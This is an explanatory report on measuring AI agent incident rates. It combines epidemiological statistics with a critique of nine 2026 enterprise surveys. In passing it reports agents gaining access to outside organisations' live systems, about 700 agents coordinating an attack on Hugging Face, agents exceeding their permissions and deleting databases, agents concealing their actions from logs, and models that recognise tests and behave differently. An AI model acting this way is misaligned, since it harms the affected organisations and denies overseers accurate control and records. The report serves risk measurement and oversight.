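# What security incident surveys and base rates can say about the risk from AI agents

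## What an incident rate measures and what a low count can show

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs commands, edits files, sends messages or calls other programs, and chooses each step based on earlier results until it finishes or something stops it. One such session is an agent run. An out-of-scope action is anything an agent does that its instructions, permissions or operator did not authorise, whether or not harm follows. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) applies this test regardless of intent and separates the attempt from its effect. The rate of effects is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share of attempts that the environment does not block, so two firms can run the same agent and record very different incident rates because one set tighter permissions.

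*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) describes several cases from the summer of 2026 in which agents that OpenAI, Anthropic or the UK AI Security Institute were training or testing gained access to the live systems of outside organisations. Published figures on how often agents cause incidents vary widely. In commercial surveys, the share of organisations affected ranges from 18% to 98%, while OpenAI counted no alerts of the highest severity in tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because a share of organisations and a count of alerts across runs measure different things.

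### Prevalence and incidence

In these surveys, prevalence is the share of organisations that had at least one incident in a period. Incidence is the number of incidents per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for an incident, measured in units such as runs, hours or miles. Epidemiologists make the same distinction between risk and rate. HealthKnowledge's *Risk and hazard*, a public-health teaching text, defines a risk as new cases divided by the number of people at risk at the start, and a rate as cases divided by the total time those people spent at risk.

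A short formula connects the two. Suppose incidents occur at a constant rate of r per run, independently of one another, and a firm makes N runs a year. The firm should then expect rN incidents. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, the chance of having none is exp(−rN), so the chance of having at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−rN).

*Going from the incidence rate (or hazard rate) function to the risk* (Hanley, 2018) uses the example of medical interns, who suffer first needle injuries at a rate of 0.0975 per intern-month, or 1.17 over a year. This is the number of first injuries to expect in a year if an uninjured colleague replaces each intern who gets hurt. It can't be a probability, because it exceeds 1. The chance that the original intern gets through the year unhurt is exp(−1.17), or 31%, so the yearly risk of injury is 69%.

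If a survey finds that 65% of organisations report an agent incident in the past year, solving 0.65 = 1 − exp(−rN) gives rN = −ln(0.35), or about 1.05 incidents per organisation, where r is the incident rate per run and N is the number of runs per organisation in a year. For a firm with 100,000 runs a year, that is one incident in about 95,000 runs. For a firm with 10 million, it is one in about 9.5 million. The same survey result is therefore compatible with agents whose incident rates per run differ a hundredfold.

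Prevalence also rises when firms run agents more often, even if the agents themselves don't change. At a rate of one incident per 95,000 runs, 10% of firms with 10,000 runs a year would have an incident. The share rises to 65% at 100,000 runs and to nearly 100% at a million. A survey that finds a jump from 10% to 65% may therefore have measured only the growth of agent use. Prevalence also has little room to rise once most firms have had an incident, and it reaches 98% at an average of only 3.9 incidents per organisation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about raw counts of crashes involving automated cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. These counts depend on both how a system behaves and how much it is used, because a system that drives more miles has more chances to crash.

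The conversion assumes that all firms are alike, which is a large simplification. Suppose instead that 60% of firms average five incidents a year and the other 40% average 0.145. Prevalence is again 65%, but the average across all firms is about 3.1 incidents, nearly three times the figure from the formula. For a given prevalence, differences between firms always raise the average, so 1.05 is the minimum. The rate per run also depends on whether the firms with many incidents are simply the firms with many runs, which can't be determined from a yes-or-no survey question.

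### From the true rate to the reported rate

Nobody observes the true incidence directly. What reaches a survey, a database or a company report is

reported rate = true rate × P(detected) × P(attributed to the agent, if detected) × P(reported, if attributed).

Detection means that a person or a monitoring system noticed the event. It depends on what the operator logs and who reads the logs, and the agent's behaviour can make it less likely. Bouke treats concealment as a missing-data problem: when agents hide what they do, the logs under-record both attempts and effects, so every rate estimated from them is too low. The logs alone can't show how large the error is, because the missing events left no record.

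Attribution means that whoever noticed the event also recognised that the agent caused it. An agent that works with an employee's credentials can leave a trail that looks like the employee's. People can also wrongly attribute events to agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 disclosures, separates cases in which the agent itself acted from those in which the AI system was the target, a person acted on its output, or researchers provoked the behaviour in a bounded security test. The agent itself acted in 380 of the 487. A respondent asked a loosely worded question about "AI agent incidents" may well count all four kinds.

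Reporting is the step at which the organisation tells someone outside it about an incident. Lin and colleagues note that the operator of a deployed system usually decides which events to log and how to define them, holds the best exposure data, and may also have an interest in the result. They do not dismiss operators' figures, since often nobody else could produce them, but they want the definitions and data access stated. Lemieux and Abouzeid similarly warn that the 2026 cases were recorded because misbehaviour was observed and disclosed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

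As a hypothetical example, if operators detect half of all incidents, attribute 60% of those correctly and report 30% of the correctly attributed ones, 9% of all incidents become public. If better monitoring then raises detection from 50% to 90%, the reported rate rises by 80% even though the agents behave as before, so a firm that improves its monitoring will appear to be becoming less secure.

The equation leaves out false reports, which add to the count instead of multiplying it. They hardly affect the count for common events but can make up most of it for rare ones. If one run in a million produces a genuine report and one in 100,000 produces a mistaken one, ten of every eleven reports are wrong.

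### No incidents in n runs

A count of zero does not show that the risk is zero, though it has long been misread that way in medicine. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) gives the usual remedy, the rule of three. If none of n patients had the event, one can be 95% confident that its true chance is at most 3/n.

The derivation takes three lines. If each run has a probability p of an incident and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

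(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so p ≈ 3/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the approximation for n above 30, though at n = 20 it still gives 15%, close to the exact 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole appendix and gall-bladder operations, none of which had recorded a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, a count of zero was compatible with a true risk as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. One series had called the operation the method of choice, which Eypasch and colleagues considered premature or even irresponsible based on a single study.

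For agents, zero incidents in 1,000 runs rules out rates above about 1 in 333, and zero in 10 million rules out rates above about 1 in 3.3 million. The rule can also be used to plan a test. To show with 95% confidence that an agent has fewer than one incident in 95,000 runs, a developer needs about 285,000 runs without an incident, and to show fewer than one in 9.5 million, about 28.5 million.

The bound fails up to one time in twenty, and *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) contains an example. In one condition of a test of tool-use workflows, the exact probability of success was known to be 1 in 70, yet none of 256 independent trials succeeded, a result with a probability of 2.5%. The rule of three would have put the upper bound at 1.2%, below the true 1.4%. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, also failed to account for the small chance of success.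 It gave a zero-width band at 25% for the overall success rate, because one kind of task in the sample had always succeeded and the other kinds never had.

All this assumes that an incident, had there been one, would have shown up. If monitoring catches only a fraction d of incidents, the chance of recording none in n runs is (1 − pd)^n, and the same steps lead to

p ≈ 3/(nd).

If 10 million runs produce no detected incidents, the upper bound on the incident rate is 1 in 3.3 million, assuming every incident would be detected. The bound rises to 1 in 330,000 if the detection probability, d, is 10%, and to 1 in 33,000 if d is 1%. If d is unknown, there is no upper bound, however many runs there are. If incidents must also be attributed and reported before they are counted, d is the product of the probabilities of detection, attribution and reporting.

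### Small counts above zero

The textbook interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when counts are very low. At zero events its width is zero, and at one event its lower limit is negative. Jovanovic and Zalenski (1997), in *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals when the number of observed events is small or zero*, warned clinicians about approximate methods for this reason. The exact interval avoids the problem by using the probability distribution of the count directly. For k observed events, the lower limit is the true rate at which k or more events would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

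When n is large and the event is rare, the limits on the expected count depend only on k. Dividing the limits below by n gives the limits on the rate per run.

| Incidents observed | Exact 95% interval for the expected number | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 | 17.0 |

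The rule of three gives the right-hand value in the top row, where the count is zero. The two upper limits in that row differ because the rule of three puts the whole 5% error on the upper side, while the two-sided interval puts half of it on the lower side.

Three incidents in 100,000 runs are therefore consistent with any true rate between about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 11,000, a fourteenfold range. Comparisons between small counts are even less reliable. Suppose a developer records five incidents one year and one the next, over the same number of runs. If the true rate had not changed, there would still be an 11% chance that at most one of the six incidents fell in the later year.

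### What a prior changes

The rule of three uses no information from before the count began. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it with the data. The usual prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which can represent past experience of a events in a + b trials. After n further trials without an event, b becomes b + n, and the mean estimate of p is a/(a + b + n).

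*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters, using an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An established contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new agent to 167 patients and see no such reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%, gives an upper bound of 0.11% and a mean of 0.022%. Several priors meant to be neutral are also in common use, and they give similar results when data are plentiful but very different ones after zero events.

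In the contrast-agent case, the prior made the new product look safer, but a prior can also make a product look riskier. For an AI agent with 100,000 incident-free runs, a uniform prior, which treats every value of p as equally likely, gives a mean estimate of 1 in 100,000 and an upper bound of 1 in 33,000, the same as the rule of three. If the previous version had five incidents in 50,000 runs and the developer counts that record in full as evidence about the new one, the mean rises to 1 in 30,000 and the upper bound to about 1 in 16,000, twice the earlier bound. Whether the old record deserves full weight depends on how much changed between the versions, which the formula can't determine.

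Winkler and colleagues also object to using an upper bound as if it were an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The upper bound on the test's false-alarm rate, 3 in 13,000, implied a chance of under 2% that she had the disorder. The mean of their posterior distribution, 1 in 14,000, implied 5.3%. Using the upper bound exaggerated the false-alarm rate and so understated the danger to the child. Anyone deciding how seriously to take the first alert from an agent monitor could make the same mistake.

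A test of 520 prompts that finds no harm is good evidence about common failures but close to none about rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, from the research arm of a security company, calculates how far such a result should move someone who is undecided between two harm rates. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the odds shift by a factor of only about 1.3.

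### Assumptions behind the bound

Every bound above takes four things for granted: the same system, the same tasks, independent runs and a known detection probability.

"The same system" means that the counted runs and future runs use the same model with the same tools, permissions and instructions. Developers replace models every few months, and strictly speaking, each replacement resets n to zero unless one argues, as with the prior above, that the old record carries over.

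The same tasks may be harder to secure. In about 34,000 test runs reported in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), agents went outside the apps they had permission to use in 25.3% of runs where a planted cue reached them and in 4.7% where it did not. Bouke calculates from developers' own figures that out-of-scope coordination between agents was about 47 times as frequent on tasks the agents never solved as on tasks they did solve. If such a ratio held generally, raising the share of unsolvable tasks from 1% to 10% would nearly quadruple the overall rate with no change in the agent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls the step from test to use the transport assumption, and notes that testing does not verify it.

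Runs are not independent when they share a cause. In the July 2026 attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which Lemieux and Abouzeid describe, about 700 agents took part after exchanging messages on an improvised board, so they were hardly 700 independent draws. Shared causes also weaken the evidence from a zero count. Suppose 100,000 clean runs came from 50 configurations, and a faulty configuration would have made all of its runs go wrong. The evidence then amounts to 50 trials, and the upper bound is about 6% of configurations, rather than the 1 in 33,000 runs that independent runs would give. Kaur raises the possibility, specific to AI models, that a model which recognises a test adopts one policy throughout, in which case more prompts would add little evidence.

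An incident count alone can't show what fraction of incidents the monitor detects. An operator can estimate this by planting incidents and seeing how many the monitor catches, but a small test gives an imprecise estimate. If the monitor catches all 20 of 20 planted incidents, the operator can be 95% confident only that the detection probability is at least 86%. That figure applies to incidents like the planted ones, and an agent that hides its actions may be much harder to catch.

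### Low rates and high risk

Even if all four assumptions hold, a low rate can produce many incidents, because the expected number is the rate multiplied by the exposure, and agents can accumulate exposure very quickly. After n clean runs, the upper bound on the rate is 3/n, so an average of three incidents in the next n runs could still be consistent with the record. At one incident per million runs, a billion runs produce about a thousand incidents. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that a model may give only safe answers in a small trial and still release dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. The paper's method extrapolates from the riskiest queries seen in testing, and its forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests contained.

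An agent's chance of completing a task can grow faster over repeated attempts than a per-attempt rate suggests. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, evaluators start an agent ten times at each of the four stages of a dangerous task, and it fails every time. If a failure always sends the agent back to the beginning, the evaluators can claim with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within 169 attempts. If the agent doesn't have to repeat stages it has passed, they can make that claim for only 10 attempts.

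Risk also depends on how severe the failures are. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) defines the expected loss per decision as the chance of a failure, times the chance that the failure causes harm, times the average size of the harm. Its example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 when new software reactivated old code. From that loss, the paper infers a 98% chance of failure for each software deployment. This doesn't follow, because the case was chosen for its failure, and a base rate would have to include the deployments that went well. The formula is still valid without that estimate. Ten million runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 3.3 million, so if a failure would cost $440 million, the expected loss could be as much as $132 per run.

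## Enterprise surveys that report agent incidents at 18% to 98% of organisations

The range of 18% to 98% comes from nine surveys of companies, conducted in 2025 and 2026, about whether AI agents had been involved in security problems. Vendors of security or agent-management software ran or sponsored eight of them. The ninth, *The agent security gap* by the technology publication VentureBeat, has the lowest figure, with 18% of 107 companies reporting a confirmed incident. *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) by NeuralTrust, which sells security software for AI, has a similar figure of 19.5%. The highest figure is from Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), in which 98% of organisations had experienced a disruptive incident. Rubrik, which sells tools for recovering data and undoing agents' mistakes, supported that study.

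The other surveys fall in between. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes cloud security, published *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), based on a survey that the agent-security vendor Zenity paid for. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* announced a survey that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) carried out for Cequence. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a poll of technology chiefs. The business-software company ServiceNow polled security leaders in the UK (ITPro, *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*) and India (NDTV Profit). Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* covers a survey of chief information security officers (CISOs) by the security company Trellix.

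| Survey | Fieldwork or publication | Respondents | What the question counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | June 2026 | 107, at companies with more than 100 employees | Confirmed agent security incident, or a near miss caught before harm | 18% confirmed, 36% near miss, 42% nothing |
| NeuralTrust | August to September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | "Has your organization experienced a security incident related to AI agents?" | 19.5% |
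| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Security incident involving an AI agent in the past year; separately, agents exceeding their permissions | 47% incident, 53% exceeded permissions |
| EMA for Cequence Security | Published August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders, at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65%: 29% with measurable impact, 36% near miss |
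| Gravitee | Published 2026 | 750 technology chiefs and vice-presidents | "Experienced or suspected" agent-related security or privacy incident in the past 12 months | 88% |
| ServiceNow, UK, in ITPro | Published 2026 | Cybersecurity leaders, number not given | Agent-related security incident in the past year | 88% |
| ServiceNow, India, in NDTV Profit | Published 2026 | 500 security leaders | Agent-related security incident in the past 12 months | 92% |
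| Trellix, in Help Net Security | Published 2026 | 600 CISOs, at companies with more than 1,000 employees | AI agent or other autonomous system "linked to" an insider incident in the past 12 months | 95% |
| Economist Enterprise for Rubrik | December 2025 to January 2026 | 804 executives, at organisations with revenue of $500 million or more | "Disruptive agent-related incident", no period stated | 98% |

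Much of this spread comes from which organisations each survey included in its denominator and which events it counted. Growth in the use of agents can't explain it, because VentureBeat's 18% dates from about five months after the fieldwork that produced the 98%. A sponsor with something to sell doesn't guarantee a high figure either, as NeuralTrust's result shows.

### Organisations without agents

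NeuralTrust's "1 in 5" figure for incidents is a share of all respondents, including organisations that had no agents. The survey gives the same base, 164 respondents, for its questions about incidents and adoption. On adoption, 46% (about 75 organisations) had not started, 40% were running pilots or proofs of concept, 10% had fully deployed agents in production and 4% were scaling them across departments. The exact incident figure, 19.5%, equals 32 organisations. If all 32 were among the roughly 89 that had at least started a pilot, prevalence in that group was 36%.

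That assumption may be wrong. Only 14% of respondents, or 23 organisations, had agents in production, which is fewer than the 32 that reported an incident. At least nine of the 32 were therefore running pilots or had no agents. An organisation without agents could truthfully report an incident "related to AI agents" if, for example, a supplier's agent had leaked its data.

The number of adopters is uncertain because NeuralTrust's report gives conflicting figures. In its summary, 72% of organisations have implemented or are scaling agents, but the survey answers on adoption give 14%, or 54% with pilots included. In a regional table, 68% of European and 74% of North American respondents are piloting or scaling agents. Given the size of those two groups in the sample, the respondents piloting or scaling in these regions alone would be 56% of all respondents, more than the 54% for the whole world.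 If 72% were right, incident prevalence among adopters would be 27% instead of 36%.

NeuralTrust also states the wrong base for its question about types of incident. It gives the base as 164 respondents and reports that 68% suffered prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in text an agent reads. That would be 112 organisations, but only 32 had any incident. The 68% makes sense only as a share of those 32, which is about 22 organisations.

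Other surveys used different inclusion criteria. Economist Enterprise surveyed only organisations with agents operating in their systems, while EMA also accepted those still evaluating them. DIGIT reported that 81% of organisations in Gravitee's poll were already beyond the planning stage. If the 88% with an actual or suspected incident are from the same set of organisations, at least 7% had or suspected an incident while still planning.

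Even a screening question can't fully establish who uses agents, because respondents disagree about what an agent is. Sinequa, a vendor of enterprise search software, surveyed 740 business and technology leaders. It found that 51% reported agents in live production, but only 13% could easily tell an agent from an AI assistant or a simple chatbot. Someone who counts a chatbot as an agent will presumably count its mistakes as agent incidents.

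But the denominator accounts for only part of the gap. Excluding non-users raises NeuralTrust's figure from 19.5% to 36%, which is still far below Economist Enterprise's 98%.

### Near misses and severity

VentureBeat and EMA both let respondents report a near miss separately from an incident with consequences, and 36% reported a near miss in each survey. Excluding near misses lowers VentureBeat's total from 54% to 18% and EMA's from 65% to 29%. These comparisons are more reliable than any comparison between different surveys because the same people gave both answers and only the threshold changed.

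The two surveys agree more closely when near misses are included than in their headline figures. VentureBeat's combined figure was 49% at companies with up to 1,000 employees and 63% at larger ones. EMA surveyed only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and its figure was 65%. Some of this agreement may be luck, because only about 35 of VentureBeat's respondents worked at the larger companies. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 79%. EMA also asked about any action outside an agent's scope, which is a broader category than a security incident.

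A near miss reflects a company's controls as well as its agents, because an agent must have done something wrong and somebody must have caught it in time. A company with poor monitoring might record the same event as an incident with impact, or never notice it. In EMA's survey, according to TechInformed, 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, and 55% could detect one within hours but had to contain it manually. The split between 29% and 36% therefore partly measures how quickly organisations react.

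The 29% also covers a wide range of harm. EMA's answer option listed data exposure and financial, operational or reputational consequences as examples of measurable impact, but TechInformed notes that the report doesn't break the answers down by type or severity. A short helpdesk interruption and a large leak of customer records could both count. The 29% is best read as the share of organisations where an out-of-scope action had some effect the respondent considered measurable.

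Some news coverage gave the wrong base for the 29% figure. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) and IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope* both present it as a share of the organisations whose agents had acted out of scope, which would mean that 38 organisations, or 19% of the sample, suffered an impact. GDN Online, which carried the text of the announcement, reports that agents acted out of scope at 65% of organisations, "including 29%" with an impact and "another 36%" with a near miss. Those two shares add up to 65% only if both refer to the whole sample, so the correct count is 59 of 202.

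The Gravitee survey sets a low threshold for what counts as an incident. Its examples range from agents that deleted databases without permission to agents that acted on outdated or incomplete information. The second is an ordinary software error that many companies would not log as a security event. Economist Enterprise's announcement doesn't define "disruptive", so one respondent may have had a cancelled order in mind and another a day-long outage. Only about 16 of 804 organisations reported no such incident, so the question hardly distinguishes between companies.

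The Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) asked how often agents exceed their intended permissions, which allows two very different headline figures. In 53% of organisations, agents do so "occasionally or sometimes", and only 8% answered that this never happens. Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, described violations as routine for nine in ten organisations, which counts everyone who did not answer "never". The press release doesn't break down the remaining 39%, who may have answered that violations are frequent or that they did not know. Only 47% reported a security incident, so some respondents evidently saw agents exceed their permissions without regarding the result as an incident.

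### Suspected, related, linked or caused

An event counts as an agent incident only if someone attributes it to an agent, and the surveys use very different standards for this. VentureBeat reported confirmed incidents separately. Gravitee published a single figure, 88%, for firms that had either experienced an incident or suspected one. Any part of that 88% could be suspicion, so the figure doesn't establish a minimum share of firms that had a real incident. Suspicion is likely to be common where monitoring is poor, because a firm that can't reconstruct what an agent did can't rule it out as the cause.

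Later accounts dropped the word "suspected". Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (March 2026) used the same research to claim that nearly 90% of firms in finance and transport report incidents "caused by autonomous systems". OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* also omitted the word, and gave the sample as 919 people instead of 750. A reader who sees only these versions would think the 88% referred to confirmed incidents.

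"AI-related" is looser in another way, because no agent has to be involved. In *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a survey by Okta, which sells identity software, 58% of respondents said yes when asked about AI-related security issues or close calls. An employee pasting customer records into a public chatbot could count, as could an event that did no harm. The figure may fairly measure how much trouble AI in general causes security teams, but it can't be compared with EMA's 65%, which concerns things that agents did.

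NeuralTrust's category, incidents "related to AI agents", is narrower but still includes attacks from outside. Prompt injection was the most common type among the organisations that had an incident. In a prompt injection, the agent may do something its operator never authorised, but an attacker triggered it. NeuralTrust's total doesn't separate these incidents from those in which an agent exceeded its scope without an attacker's help, so it can't be used to estimate how often the second kind happens.

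Trellix asked whether an agent or other autonomous system was linked to an insider incident, meaning a security failure that involves someone or something with legitimate access. An agent can be linked to an incident that a person caused, such as when an employee uses one to copy files before leaving for a competitor. The survey's breakdown of incidents by source is closer to a measure of causation. Among the 587 companies that reported an insider incident, careless or accidental actions by people accounted for 43% of incidents on average, deliberate abuse for 29%, and AI or autonomous systems for 28%. Both the 95% and the 28% can be true, because a company with many insider incidents is counted in the 95% if only one of them was linked to AI.

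Only 78% of Trellix's respondents included agents and machine identities in their definition of insider risk. At least 17% of companies therefore linked an agent to an insider incident even though their own definition excluded agents.

Wording doesn't explain all of the variation, since similar questions have produced quite different results. ITPro reports that nearly half of respondents to a survey by the security firm Salt Labs had observed an agent doing something unintended or unauthorised. In a 2025 survey for the identity-software company SailPoint, 80% of organisations reported unintended actions by their agents, according to SecurityBrief Asia, but only 39% reported the most common specific example, access to unauthorised systems or resources. Within five days, the Cloud Security Alliance published two figures for agent incidents in the past year, 47% from the Zenity survey and 65%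 in *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026).

These surveys recruited different people at different times, so their results can't show how much of each gap comes from the wording of the question. A pollster could measure this directly with a split-ballot experiment, which involves dividing one sample at random, giving each half a different wording and comparing the answers. Gravitee could have measured the effect of adding "or suspected" by asking one half about "experienced" incidents and the other about "experienced or suspected" ones.

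### What the lowest figures support

In VentureBeat's survey, 19 companies (18%) reported agent incidents, as did 32 (19.5%) in NeuralTrust's. If both samples were random, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 11% to 26% for VentureBeat and 14% to 26% for NeuralTrust. But VentureBeat describes its sample as self-selected and its results as directional, so its interval doesn't account for selection bias, which may be a larger source of error than chance.

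VentureBeat's sample may contain too many companies with incidents. Of the companies that had an incident or near miss, 42% planned to buy or replace agent-security tools within 90 days, compared with 14% of the rest, and people shopping for such tools may be more willing to fill in a survey about them. Undetected incidents, on the other hand, make the reported figure too low. The 18% figure therefore can't be treated as either a minimum or a maximum for companies in general.

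The low figures still show that by mid-2026 dozens of companies had reported what they considered an agent security incident, so the problem was not confined to the AI developers whose test agents made the news. A company that plans to give agents access to its systems has good reason to prepare for an incident. It can't take 18% as its own chance of having one, because that chance depends on how many agents it runs, what they do and what they have permission to access.

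The 42% of VentureBeat's respondents who reported nothing, and the roughly one-third of EMA's who knew of no out-of-scope action, are weak evidence that agents at those companies behaved well. In EMA's survey, 46% of organisations could not easily and completely produce a record of what a given agent had done over the previous 30 days. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* adds that seven of the 202 respondents most often first learned of out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. Organisations in either position may report no incidents only because they have not yet learned of them.

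VentureBeat also compared companies by how they manage credentials, the keys and passwords that give an agent access. Of the 74 companies where at least some agents shared credentials, 47 (63.5%) had an incident or near miss, compared with 9 of the 22 (40.9%) where every agent had its own limited identity. VentureBeat suggests that this gap is significant, but a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The gap could also appear even if sharing credentials had no effect, because companies with more agents have more chances for an incident and will probably find it harder to give each agent its own identity.

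### Why these surveys give no rate per agent or per run

None of the nine headline percentages comes with a count of incidents or a measure of exposure. ServiceNow's UK survey is the closest to providing a rate, because it also covered how many agents each firm runs. It found that 51% of firms had 100 to 999 agents and 38% had 1,000 or more. If 88% of firms had at least one incident, the average was at least 0.88 incidents per firm. If that average also applied to firms with 100 to 999 agents, a firm with 100 would have had at least one incident a year per 114 agents, and a firm with 999 at least one per 1,135. The survey can't provide a maximum, because a firm with 50 incidents gives the same answer as a firm with one.

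The agent counts are doubtful too. Only 53% of the UK security teams had a full and accurate record of every agent in production, and 24% had found unregistered agents running, compared with 37% in India. SecureWorld reports that in EMA's survey more than 43% of organisations had between six and 20 distinct active agents and nearly 40% had more than 20. ServiceNow's much larger numbers may reflect larger firms, but the two surveys may also have counted different things. One company might count a customer-service agent once, while another counts every running copy.

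Gravitee estimates that large firms in the US and UK have 3 million agents, that 47% of them lack active monitoring and security, and that about 1.5 million are therefore "at risk of going rogue". This figure measures supervision, so it can include agents that have never done anything wrong. Dividing the number of firms with incidents by 3 million agents would not give an incident rate either, because the poll covered 750 people and recorded whether a firm had an incident, not how many.

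The number of runs per agent is another unknown, because one agent may process invoices thousands of times a day while another prepares a report once a quarter. The surveys could have produced at least a rough rate of incidents per run by asking each company how many incidents it had recorded and how many runs its agents had made over the same period. Many respondents could not have answered, which would have shown how reliable their "yes" or "no" was.

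## Who answers a security survey and what they can see: the Cloud Security Alliance survey of January 2026

In a security survey, a company's incidents are reported by one person, who chose to take part and can report only what they know. The Cloud Security Alliance survey behind one of the 65% figures above is a useful example because the Alliance disclosed its sponsor's role. The Alliance ran the survey online in January 2026 and collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software that finds AI agents and controls their access, paid for the survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then analysed the answers. The stated purpose was to understand the industry's "knowledge, attitudes, and opinions", but the headline findings are about events. About 272 respondents, or 65%, reported at least one agent-related incident in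 the past year.

### Recruitment

The press release doesn't explain how the Alliance found its respondents. A SurveyMonkey invitation titled *The Age of Autonomous Action* appears to be for this survey, since its topics match the report's. It advertised a five-minute survey of about 29 questions, with 50 gift cards worth $10 and a pair of Apple earphones as prizes. It also listed the themes in advance, including how organisations detect "shadow agents", agents that people set up without telling the security or IT department.

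If the Alliance invited its own members and contacts, it surveyed a selected group. Companies whose staff follow a cloud-security organisation probably use more agents than the average company, so more of them will have had an incident. They may also have better controls, which would lower the share that had one, and better monitoring, which would raise the number of incidents they know about. On balance, this selection would probably make the 65% too high as an estimate for companies in general.

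Interest in the topic probably raises the figure further, because someone who has dealt with an incident caused by an agent has more reason to answer a survey about shadow agents than someone whose company has no agents. Other factors can lower the figure, such as company lawyers telling staff not to discuss an incident.

### The sponsor's influence

A sponsor can influence a survey without altering any answers, by choosing the topics, the answer options and the headline. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), a post on Token's blog, describes a product that discovers unknown agents, identifies their owners and deals with agents that nobody needs any more. The survey covered the same topics. Of its respondents, 82% had discovered unknown agents and only 21% had a formal process for retiring old ones. These may well be real problems, but a company that sells prompt filters would probably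 have asked about different ones.

Two other surveys by the Alliance also found a shortage of what their sponsors sell. Oasis Security, which sells identity security, paid for the survey announced in the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026). Strata Identity paid for another, in which the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) concluded that identity systems designed for people can't keep up with agents.

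The publicity also overstated some of the survey's findings. The press release was headlined "82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments", but respondents had reported discovering previously unknown agents in the past year. Those agents were no longer unknown, and the companies may have shut them down. Simko writes that one in three enterprises report financial losses and six in ten report data exposure. By his own account, those shares (35% and 61%) refer to organisations that had an incident, so they amount to about 23% and 40% of the whole sample. Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the page that offers the report for download, presents the 61% as a share of incidents, although a company counts towards it even if only one of its incidents exposed data.

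These changes don't affect the 65% itself, which the sponsor could influence only through the questionnaire. For instance, if questions about shadow agents came before the question about incidents, respondents may have been more likely to count discovering a shadow agent as an incident.

### One person answering for a whole organisation

A network engineer at a company with 20,000 employees may never hear about an incident in the finance department. This makes the reported share too low. If respondents at affected companies had an 80% chance of knowing about an incident, and nobody reported one by mistake, a reported share of 65% would mean a true share of 81%.

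The reported incident rate is also biased upward, because the Alliance counted responses and didn't state how many organisations they came from. Several colleagues could have reported the same incident. Large companies have more staff who might be invited, and probably more agents, so they may count for more than they would in a sample of companies.

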